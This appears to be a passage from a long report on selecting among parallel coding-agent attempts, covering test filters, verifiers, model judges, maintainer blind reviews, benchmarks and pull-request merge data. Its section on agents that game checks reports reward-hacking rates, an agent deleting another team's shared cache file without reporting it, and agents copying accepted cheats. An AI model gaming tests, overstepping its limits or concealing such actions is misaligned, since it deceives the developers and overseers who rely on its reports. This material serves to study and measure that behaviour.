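A program can use a project's existing tests to select among attempts. It applies each diff to a clean copy of the project, runs the test suite and drops the attempts that fail. The suite checks whether old behaviour still works but seldom covers the behaviour the developer has just asked for, so many wrong attempts pass. It can also reject a correct attempt if the request was to change something that an old test still requires. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, running the existing tests before the vote added 8 solved Python tasks, and the testing took an estimated six-plus minutes per task.

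A model can fill part of the gap by writing new tests from the request. A good test fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. But the test may rest on the same misunderstanding as the patch, as it would in the refund example.

Bahrami and colleagues reduced this problem by exchanging tests between attempts. Each of the eight runs had produced a patch and its own tests, and the selector ran every run's tests on every patch. It picked the patch with the best weighted average, with 30% of the weight on tests for the reported bug and 70% on tests that check existing behaviour. Judging each patch only by its own run's tests solved 346 tasks, little better than a typical single run (334 to 343). Exchanging the tests raised that to 376, but part of the gain was available without running any tests, since picking the smallest patch solved 362. The selector also picked the shortest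 patch when scores tied, and at least two different patches tied for the best score on 304 of 495 tasks.

In *SWEPatchTest*, the largest study of generated tests as filters, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 agent configurations write tests for 619 tasks, then ran those tests on 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the highest share of incorrect patches, 88.6%, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of the incorrect patches and accepted 76.5% of the correct ones. Even the best configuration's tests reproduced the original problem and judged all of a task's patches correctly on only 9.2% of tasks. The team had removed tasks that were easy to write tests for, so generated tests may do better on ordinary work.

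If those averages held on a task with p = 1/3, a patch that passed GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would be correct about 69% of the time, compared with about 60% for Claude Opus 4.8's tests. Sol's stricter tests allow a higher maximum success rate, but reaching it takes more attempts because the tests reject half of the correct patches.

In one case from Lu and colleagues, a single test made both kinds of mistake. Caddy, a web server, failed to start when a setting meant to accept several network addresses contained more than one. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the broken code and passed on the official fix. But the test didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted an incorrect patch. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which nobody had asked for, so it rejected a correct patch that didn't produce one.

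### Agreement between attempts

Agreement among attempts can guide the choice without anyone having to write down the expected answer. This assumes that correct attempts resemble one another, while wrong ones fail in different ways. The repair system in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) converts patches to a standard form, groups identical fixes, and selects one from the largest group. If no patch is valid, it selects nothing.

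Requiring patches to match exactly is a strict test, because two correct fixes may use different names or put a check in a different place. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, instead scored each patch by how much it overlapped with the others. Choosing among four attempts per task this way solved 48.0% of tasks, compared with 44.9% for random choice. A more elaborate measure compared the parts of the model that were active while it processed each patch, and reached 48.2%.

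Comparing what the versions do, instead of their code, avoids the problem of wording. In the online shop, a program could run every version on the same thousand past orders, group the versions that produce the same totals, and choose from the largest group. How well this works depends on whether the wrong versions agree with each other. Suppose there are three attempts, each with a 1/3 chance of being right. If the wrong ones all produce different results, choosing from the largest group, or at random when none agree, gives a correct version 41% of the time. If the wrong ones all make the same mistake, the majority is right only 26% of the time, which is worse than the 33% for a single attempt. *EGSS* (2026) calls these consensus errors. For example, if six of eight versions wrongly round refunds to the nearest cent, this method will choose a version with that bug.

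### Trained verifiers and model judges

A trained verifier is a model trained on many labelled runs to estimate whether a new run succeeded. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) presents one that reads the complete record of a run, including the agent's commands and their output, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Using it to choose among 32 runs of Qwen3-Coder-Max on SWE-bench Verified raised the share of tasks solved from 67.0% for a single run to 74.6%. An older method that ranked the same runs by generated tests reached only 65.0%, below the single-run rate.

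Verifiers differ widely in quality. In *SWE-World* (2026), one verifier raised an agent's result from 55.0% to 68.2% with eight attempts, while two earlier ones reached only about 59%. Shum and colleagues found that results from verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse as the number of attempts grew. The selector takes the attempt with the highest score, so each extra attempt adds another chance that a wrong one with an inflated score will be chosen.

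A verifier can also be too strict for the number of attempts. Iyengar examined one that filtered patches from an agent with a 32.5% success rate on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate to 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct patches and there were no other attempts to replace them. Iyengar's planning method sets the threshold from a small labelled sample. It used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

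A model judge needs no special training. It receives the request and the competing diffs and picks the better one. In *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026), the judge compares two diffs using relevant changes from the project's history. It is told to consider only logical correctness, ignoring length, style and the number of comments, and not to write a third patch. These rules guard against favoring polished code, but a judge that only reads the code can still miss an error that running it would immediately reveal.

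Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar studied eight model judges on mathematics problems and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine changed the share of problems solved by at most 0.3 percentage points. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine calls added 4.8 points when choosing among 64 attempts. The study used written answers, not code, but a coding team can check for the same overlap by counting how often its judges approve the same bad patch.

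Many systems use several signals in sequence. *InfCode-C++* (2025) first removes patches that differ only in form, then runs old and new tests on the rest, and asks models to vote only if more than one patch remains. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports that selection worked better with both tests and a trained verifier than with either alone.

### A person comparing finished versions

A developer may know things that appear in neither the request nor the tests, such as the shop's refund rule, but not think of them when reading a single diff. Seeing two versions give different totals for the same refund can remind the developer of the rule. It is then more useful to decide which total is right than to count how many versions produced each one, because counting would only repeat the majority vote.

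This fails when every version contains the same error, because there is no difference to notice. At 25 minutes per attempt, the figure used earlier, judging eight versions also takes more than three hours, for a job that would take an hour by hand. It makes sense to use tests and automatic comparison to narrow the field to two or three versions that behave differently, and to have the developer examine the cases where their results differ. All the experiments described above automated the final choice, so they don't show how well people would make it.

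### Combining parts of several attempts

Sometimes no attempt is entirely right, but each has a part worth keeping. The developer can take whole files from different attempts, or smaller blocks such as one function.

Yang and colleagues give an example from Django. Its command for opening a database shell started the database program with an empty set of environment variables instead of the user's own. The fix needed one change in the code that prepares the variables and another in the code that starts the program. All six submitted patches failed, because three got only the first change right and three got only the second. A patch combining the two correct changes passed the official tests.

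Their method breaks each patch into small edits and keeps only those that appear in at least two patches. The table shows that this step solved 5 more Python tasks and 6 more tasks in other languages than the team's selector alone. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore came from better selection rather than from combining edits. The method also discards a correct edit if only one attempt found it, whereas a developer who understands the code could keep it.

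Asking a model to write a merged patch worked much worse than asking it to pick one of the submitted patches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 396 Python tasks when it picked a patch and 317 when it wrote one. On 96 tasks, the patch it wrote was malformed or did not fit the code. On 92 tasks, it wrote a new patch that failed even though it had been given a correct one. The model answered in a single response. An agent that could apply its patch and run the tests would catch at least the malformed ones.

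Parts that work in their own attempts can break when combined, because each relies on choices made elsewhere in the same attempt. Suppose the shop's rounding function expects cents in one attempt, while another attempt has better refund code but passes amounts in euros. Each attempt passes its tests. If the developer takes the function from the first and the refund file from the second, git reports no conflict, because it checks for overlapping text changes and these are in different files. The combined program then rounds €12.34 as if it were 12.34 cents.

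Earlier test results are therefore weak evidence that a combination works. Yang and colleagues could look up stored results for every submitted patch, but had to run the tests again for each patch their method built. A developer can make errors easier to trace by starting from the best attempt, adding one part at a time and running the full suite after each step. The new code also needs a test that uses the combined parts together, such as one that sends a refund through the shared function, since neither attempt's own tests probably cover that pairing.

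### Support in current tools

Claude Code can run and judge parallel attempts from one request. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* (2026) gives an example request for the agent to explore three solutions to each bug in parallel worktrees and have a judge review them critically. A worktree is a separate working copy of the same git project, so the attempts cannot overwrite one another's files. The guide also recommends a reviewer with a fresh context, because the first agent's reasoning will not influence it. That removes one source of shared error, but a judge built on the same model may still miss the same problems. Such workflows can start hundreds of agents, and Anthropic advises trying them on a small part of the work first to gauge their usage.

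Developers can also start the attempts themselves. Agent view, which Anthropic calls a research preview, lists all of a user's background sessions on one screen. Each request typed there starts a new session that draws separately on the user's quota. The documentation recommends agent view for several independent tasks, but a developer can also enter the same task three times. A short model-written summary shows what each session is doing or has produced, and a coloured label shows the status of its pull request. The "Ready for review" group includes pull requests with failing checks, so being listed there doesn't show that an attempt is correct.

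## Plausible, correct and fit to merge

The studies in the previous section mostly counted an attempt as correct if it passed a benchmark's hidden tests. Developers want the change to do what they asked for, even in cases that no test covers, and the people responsible for a project also care how the code is written. An attempt can meet one of these standards and fail another, so the success rate p depends on which standard a developer applies.

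### Four standards for one change

Suppose the online shop charges €5 for shipping, and a developer asks an agent to make shipping free for orders of €50 or more. The agent returns a function and a test:

```python
def shipping_cost(items):
    total = sum(item.price for item in items)
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5

def test_shipping_cost():
    assert shipping_cost([Item(price=60, quantity=1)]) == 0
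    assert shipping_cost([Item(price=20, quantity=1)]) == 5
```

The function ignores quantities. When a customer buys three €20 shirts, it counts €20 instead of €60 and charges for shipping. It still looks right because it is short, the names are clear and the condition matches the request. It also passes its test.

Multiplying each price by its quantity would make the function do what the developer wanted. The shop's maintainers, who decide what enters its shared code, might still reject the corrected function if the program already has one that adds up an order. If there are two copies of the calculation, someone will eventually update one to handle vouchers and forget the other.

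| Standard | Who or what judges it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It looks right | A person reading the diff | Behaviour the reader did not think of |
| It passes the tests | A program | Any input that no test covers |
| It does what the developer wanted | The person who asked for it | Code that is hard to maintain |
| The maintainers would merge it | The people responsible for the project | Errors that the maintainers overlook |

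Plausible code meets the first two standards, whether or not it meets the others. A change can also fail an early standard and meet a later one. For example, a correct patch for the Caddy web server failed the generated test because the test checked for an error message that nobody had asked for.

### METR's blind review

METR, the nonprofit behind the productivity study mentioned earlier, has twice compared how often agents' code passes tests with how often it is fit to merge. In August 2025 it reported on 18 tasks from two open-source projects, which had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' own tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

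Four of those 15 changes had passed all the tests, but one of them still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of these four mergeable, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task. They called their estimates rough, and this average rests on only four changes.

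For its larger study, published in March 2026, METR had four active maintainers judge patches. Two were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 that people had written and the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them where any patch came from. The AI patches came from runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified.

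The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they would with a real pull request. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR made some choices that favoured the agents. It removed debugging files the agents had left behind, told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automatic grader, and asked them to overlook missing tests.

For the main comparison, METR sent out for review only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted the rest as rejected. In a side check of 27 tasks, it found one where a valid patch had failed the tests, so this shortcut probably lowered the agents' results only slightly.

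The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests.

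The reasons for rejection differed in seriousness. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or contained bugs. Others fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. The maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without getting the core function right. They accepted only slightly more from Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

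METR also expressed the gap in terms of task length, measured by how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. The range of task lengths in SWE-bench Verified is too narrow for precise estimates, but the difference is large.

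The study does not show that agents cannot write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to the review, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. Many of the quality problems look fixable with a better request or a single round of comments. The reviewing was also somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers had no continuous integration to run the project's checks.

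The gap's trend is much less certain than its size. Automatic scores rose about 9.6 points a year faster than maintainer acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with the gap widening, shrinking or staying the same.

### How much reviewers disagree

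Someone with the power to merge them had already approved all 47 human patches, but when maintainers of the same projects reviewed them again, they accepted only 68% and rejected about 15. If the patches really were mergeable, the maintainers wrongly rejected nearly a third of them.

Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. A project's standards can rise over the years, and a maintainer who can't run the usual checks has reason to be careful. The maintainers also rated the average human patch 90% of the way to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about final details.

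Disagreement over details does not explain away the gap. METR repeated the analysis with a more lenient standard, counting any test-passing patch that a maintainer judged to be more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The models' scores were again roughly half their test scores.

METR's correction for noise rests on an assumption that the earlier acceptance formula makes visible. With m, the true share of mergeable patches, in place of p, the formula becomes

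share accepted = ma + (1 − m)b

Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 gives m, the share of patches that are mergeable, only if maintainers accept 68% of mergeable patches (a = 0.68) and no unmergeable ones (b = 0). With 34% of patches accepted, m is then 50%. If maintainers also accept 10% of unmergeable patches and the overall acceptance rate is still 34%, m falls to 41%.

The baseline is also uncertain. With 47 patches, a 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted figure between 42% and 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, so "about half" is a fairer description of the result than a more exact number.

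A developer who rejects an agent's correct work loses time. In the earlier example, with p = 1/3, the developer accepted 90% of correct attempts and 20% of incorrect ones. If they accepted only 68% of the correct ones, they would need 2.8 attempts on average instead of 2.3. Precision would also fall from 69% to 63%, because they would accept fewer correct attempts but the same share of incorrect ones.

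### Measurements on 2026 models

The newest model METR tested dates from late 2025. The most detailed newer measurements come from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers built its 150 original tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The requests are about a third as long as those in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines.

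Each task's author writes down in advance what they would require of a submission, and programs and language models apply those criteria without a maintainer reading the agents' submissions. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A submission that fails any blocker scores zero. One that passes them all gets a weighted score that also reflects less important criteria, such as readability.

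Several of the checks go beyond ordinary tests:

- A scope check limits which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add.
- Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail.
- When a valid solution uses different function names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests so that they can still run.

In one task, a change could behave correctly and still fail. The task was to send all of a C++ project's warnings through one new function, which would add the prefix "warning:" and print to the error stream. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest straight to the error stream. The output is correct for now, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go to the file and the others will still appear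 on the screen. The maintainer had made bypassing the function a reason to block the merge.

The newest scores are in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, Grok 4.7 with 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon with 26.3%. Opus 5.5 also had the best score on version 1.1, which has easier tasks, with 54.6%.

The average score is the share of submissions that clear every blocker multiplied by the average score of those submissions, so it isn't the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Opus 5.5 averaged 45.5%, and since no submission can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of its submissions must have cleared every blocker. If those submissions scored 85% on average, about 54% would have cleared every blocker.

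Version 2.0 requires larger changes and has 43% more blocking criteria. The two leading models scored 9 to 11 points lower than on version 1.1, while the six others that Cognition compared scored 19 to 27 points lower. Models with similar scores on the easier version therefore had very different scores on version 2.0. A team choosing between models should test them on work as large and as loosely specified as its own.

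A second benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, supports the same conclusion. Listed by Snorkel AI, it requires both correctness and "taste" at the level of a senior engineer. The top four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each solved 34.7% of the tasks.

Neither FrontierCode nor Senior SWE-bench directly measures how far the gap has moved since METR's study. METR compared test results with maintainers' verdicts on the same patches, while the benchmarks combine correctness and quality in a single score. Their tasks are also harder than METR's, where the human patches changed only about 17 lines on average.

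Scores on successive versions of FrontierCode don't form a clean trend either. Claude Opus 4.8 led version 1.0 in June 2026 with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks, well below the scores on version 1.1 in October. Better models probably account for part of the rise, but the rules also differ. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives zero to any run flagged for unfair internet use, such as consulting a source that contains the solution.

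The 2026 results show that the best models still often fall short of a maintainer's standard on demanding tasks, but not that the gap is still 24 points. They also do not estimate how many agent-written pull requests real projects accept, which depends on the tasks people choose and the revisions they ask for.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

Part of METR's gap comes from taste and convention, but part comes from incorrect code. The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem, although each had passed tests written for that problem. Before SWE-bench Verified was released, people checked it to screen out tests that would reject valid fixes. That helps prevent wrong rejections, but it doesn't address test suites that are too easy to pass.

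Stronger tests reveal the weakness, as they did in the short Python exercises that Stroebl et al. and Iyengar studied. A change to a large project can go wrong in many more places, and the tests cover a smaller share of them.

Cognition tries to find such holes before an agent does. Each task's author acts as a lazy or hostile programmer, trying to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If the grader rejects it, the criteria are too rigid. Human authors and Cognition's own agent both look for weaknesses.

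Lu and colleagues report that this work produced an 81% improvement over other benchmarks. Their announcement describes the figure in one place as a lower rate of wrong acceptances than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another as fewer grading errors, both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, than other leading benchmarks. These are different claims, and both come from the company that built the grader. The procedure is sound, and a team can apply it to its own tests by trying to pass them with code known to be wrong.

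### Kinds of plausible error

Plausible errors differ in how a reviewer can find them. The shipping function misses an edge case: it works on ordinary inputs but fails on some that the agent did not consider. A reviewer can look for such errors by trying more inputs, such as several items, an empty basket or an order of exactly €50. People miss edge cases too. When Cognition audited solutions taken from real projects for FrontierCode 2.0, it often found subtle missed edge cases, and an automated audit found a security vulnerability in code from one of the projects.

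A related error is fixing a bug in the place the request mentions and leaving the same bug elsewhere. Cognition now checks for this in its grading, under the name "thoroughness". If the request describes a fault in one code path and a parallel path has the same fault, the agent should fix both. A diff shows only the lines that changed, so the reviewer has to search the rest of the program to find this error.

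Testing more inputs does not help when the agent has solved the wrong problem. Suppose the shop's customers complain that they see two charges for one order. The agent finds that the order page lists each payment twice and removes the duplicate line. A new test confirms that the page now shows one payment, but the shop is still charging the card twice. The agent misunderstood the complaint, so the reviewer needs to reread it and check a customer's card record.

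Bugs that a change causes elsewhere can be just as hard to see in a diff. Suppose the agent makes the shipping function return the word "Free" instead of 0, so that the checkout page reads better. The page works, but at the end of the month the invoicing program crashes when it tries to add "Free" to a sum of money. Running the whole test suite will catch this if somebody has written a test for invoices. Otherwise the reviewer has to find every place that uses the function.

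Duplicated or needless code leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, at least at first. METR's 2025 report gives an example from a task about cutting up text without splitting emoji and other characters made of several parts. The human solution calls a function that counts such characters. The agent wrote its own helper to find all the boundaries between characters, added three input checks that the human version doesn't have, and included a special case for a count of zero. That case can never occur, because the line before it sets the count to the number of boundaries plus one. None of this makes the result wrong, but every later reader has to work out whether the extra code matters.

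Tests can also confirm the mistaken behaviour. An agent that misread the shipping rule might add a test in which three €20 shirts cost €5 to ship. A reviewer skimming the test names would conclude that someone had thought about quantities. FrontierCode's requirement that new tests fail on the old code wouldn't catch this mistake. The old code has no shipping function, so any test of that function fails on it, even one with the wrong expected value. To notice that €5 is wrong, the reviewer has to read the expected values, which is slower.

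### Agents that game the checks

In the errors described so far, the agent was trying to do the task. An agent can also pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this during ordinary tasks. For each model, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

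The rates for 20 models run from 0.8% to 62.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives figures for the rest of the range:

| Model or group | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0 to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1% |
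| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large for chance to explain. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The measure covers more than gaming a test suite. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. It had succeeded by the obvious criterion, free space. Because the scenarios include cases like this, a developer can't infer from the rates what share of an agent's diffs will contain a gamed check.

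Keeping only the attempts that pass the tests raises the share that game them, because gamed attempts pass while some honest ones fail. For example, suppose that honest attempts pass 60% of the time and gamed attempts always pass. If an agent cheats in 4.1% of its attempts, gamed ones make up about 7% of those that pass. If it cheats in 50.9%, they make up about 63%. Running more attempts and keeping one that passes does not lower either share. The developer needs a different kind of check, such as tests that the agent can neither see nor change.

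How often an agent cheats also depends on what it has been told and shown. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too.

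Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, as 34% of the agents that could see a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected still cheated. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to read, 70% of the agents that had seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

Vaid studied agents that share a record of their work, so the results don't apply directly to a developer running one agent alone. They do give another reason to keep parallel attempts separate. They also matter when a developer restarts after catching and rejecting a gamed attempt, because that attempt may still be in the files or the conversation, where the next agent can read it.

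## What reviewers keep, change and reject

Benchmarks such as FrontierCode set the tasks and the standard in advance. In everyday work, developers decide which tasks to give an agent, which attempts to submit and what to do with the results. Open-source projects make many of these decisions in public on GitHub, a site where developers host code and discuss pull requests. Researchers have collected records of these decisions, and surveys provide some of the reasons they leave out.

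### Merge rates by agent and task

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers searched GitHub for traces the agents leave, such as branch names beginning with "codex/" or the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger version with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. The data end in mid-2025, so the merge rates below are for much weaker agents than those of late 2026.

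Most analyses include only projects that many GitHub users have starred, which leaves out small personal projects. The table compares the original figures with those that *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) and *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) report for the larger version.

| Producer | Li, Zhang and Hassan: over 500 stars, open pull requests count as unmerged | Ehsani and colleagues: over 100 stars, open pull requests count as unmerged | Nakashima and colleagues: at least 100 stars, closed pull requests only |
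|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| People | 76.8% | not given | 82.6% |

Codex is 11.5 points behind people in one column and 3.2 points ahead in another. Excluding open pull requests explains only part of the reversal, since doing so in the original data still leaves Codex behind, at about 75% compared with 83% for people. The rest comes from a different set of projects and dates. The human pull requests in the last column also appear to be the original sample from projects with over 500 stars, so that column compares agents and people on different projects. Timing can also distort such comparisons. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes human records fetched so late that a person's pull request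 could have had eleven more months to be resolved than an agent's from the same day.

Projects merge agents' work most often when it carries little risk. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes and 79% of their changes to continuous integration, but 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. For documentation, Li, Zhang and Hassan found higher merge rates for Codex (88.6%) and Claude Code (85.7%) than for people (76.5%), though the Claude Code figure rests on about 14 pull requests. The mix of tasks does not explain most of the differences between agents. On bug fixes alone, projects merged 82% of Codex's pull requests and 42% of Copilot's.

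### What changes before the merge

A closer comparison comes from Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. They took 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between February and April 2025, and matched them with 567 that the same developers had made in the same projects without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code group and 91.0% of the other. Their counts also give the full split between keeping, changing and rejecting:

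| Outcome | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged as first submitted | 46% | 53% |
| Revised, then merged | 38% | 38% |
| Closed without merging | 16% | 9% |

Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of the Claude Code group and 58.5% of the other group needed no revision, meaning that they had a single commit. Chance could explain the difference. In both groups, developers who revised a pull request typically added two commits. The percentages don't account for repairs that developers made before submitting.

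Of the 214 Claude Code pull requests that people revised and merged, 47.7% received bug fixes, 29.0% documentation updates, 27.1% refactoring and 23.4% style corrections. Some received more than one kind of change. A recurring fault was optimistic error handling. In one case, the agent's code logged a warning and continued when a file operation failed, and the revision made it stop. Claude co-wrote at least one later commit in 41.1% of the revised pull requests, so many developers also used the agent to make the revisions.

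Reviewers seem to prompt only a minority of such repairs. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged agent pull requests from AIDev. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 7.7% a reviewer added commits directly. They saw neither in 79.1% of them. Watanabe and colleagues counted every later commit, including those by the developer who ran the agent, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Reviewers took part in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from Copilot but only 1 of 167 from Codex.

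### Why a merge rate is not a success rate

A developer can discard bad attempts before anyone else sees them. If the developer in the earlier example submitted only the accepted attempts, a colleague who never made mistakes would merge 69% of them, about twice the agent's one-third success rate. Copilot's pull requests go through less of this filtering. As *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains, a maintainer assigns Copilot an issue, and the agent writes the change and opens the pull request itself. Its failures are therefore public, while those of an agent on a developer's own machine often aren't.

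A merge does not prove that anyone checked the code. Li, Zhang and Hassan found no explicit review on 58.2% of agent pull requests and 75.3% of human ones. Someone may have read the diff before merging it, but GitHub has no record of their assessment.

Whether a pull request is merged also depends on who has permission to merge it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests for performance fixes in the same repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Projects merged about 95% of the approved ones in both groups. Of those without approval, 61% of the people's were still merged, usually by their authors, but only 12% of the agents' were. These figures imply overall merge rates of about 41% for agents and 80% for people. More than half of that gap comes from merges that no third party had approved,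 which are weak evidence of how reviewers judged the code.

### Reasons for rejection

Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. Ehsani and colleagues classified 600 rejected agent pull requests, 38 of which were no longer accessible.

| Reason | Agents (Nakashima and colleagues) | People (Nakashima and colleagues) | Agents (Ehsani and colleagues) |
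|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated one | 69.0% | 62.4% | no separate category |
| Abandoned or inactive | 7.5% | 2.8% | 38.0% |
| Duplicate, or replaced by other work | 9.2% | 15.6% | 23.7% |
| Code that fails, is wrong or is incomplete | 1.1% | 0.9% | 22.2% |
| Too large to review | 1.5% | 0% | no separate category |
| Distrust of AI-written code | 0.2% | 0% | no separate category |

The two studies differ so widely on faulty code mainly because they counted different evidence. Ehsani and colleagues included failed builds and tests, which make up 99 of their 133 cases. Nakashima and colleagues looked for a reason in the discussion, so they would probably count a change that failed its tests and was closed without comment as unexplained.

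Peralta and colleagues also used test results, and they kept only pull requests with human comments. Of 353 rejections, they attributed 35.7% to a clear failure by the agent and 31.2% to the project's workflow, and could not explain 33.1%. Agent failures made up just over half of the rejections they could explain. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises a classification by Hindi and colleagues, which also found that functional failures were the most common problem among rejected pull requests with review comments. Faulty code is therefore a leading reason for rejection when people engage with a change, but many changes are closed before anyone does.

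Abandonment can reflect a tool's settings more than a decision about the code. Devin closes its own pull requests after a period without activity, and inactivity accounted for 32.1% of the rejections of Devin's pull requests in Nakashima and colleagues' sample. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejections to problems on the provider's side, such as an agent reaching its usage limit or submitting nothing.

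Rejections for duplication are also hard to interpret. A developer who runs three attempts in parallel, submits each as a pull request and merges one will record two rejections, even if all three were correct. Some pull requests are experiments that developers never meant to merge. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a manual check of 60 rejected agent pull requests found that only 44 had been intended for merging.

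Reviewers seldom give size as the reason for rejecting a pull request, but larger ones are merged somewhat less often. Ehsani and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random unmerged pull request is larger than a random merged one, minus the chance that it is smaller. For lines changed, it was 0.17, which means that, ignoring ties, the unmerged one is larger about 58% of the time. Failed checks mattered more, and each additional one lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

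Open distrust was rarer still. Nakashima and colleagues found one case among 545, in which a project owner closed a Claude Code contribution and promised to "name and shame" such work with a "SLOP badge". Reviewers may also distrust agents without saying so. The infrastructure study found that the merge rate for pull requests with a disclosed agent was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than for human ones in the same repositories, while projects merged undisclosed agent work about as often as human work for most kinds of change. The type of change did not explain the gap, but developers who disclose their agents may differ from others in ways the study could not measure.

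### What reviewers say they require

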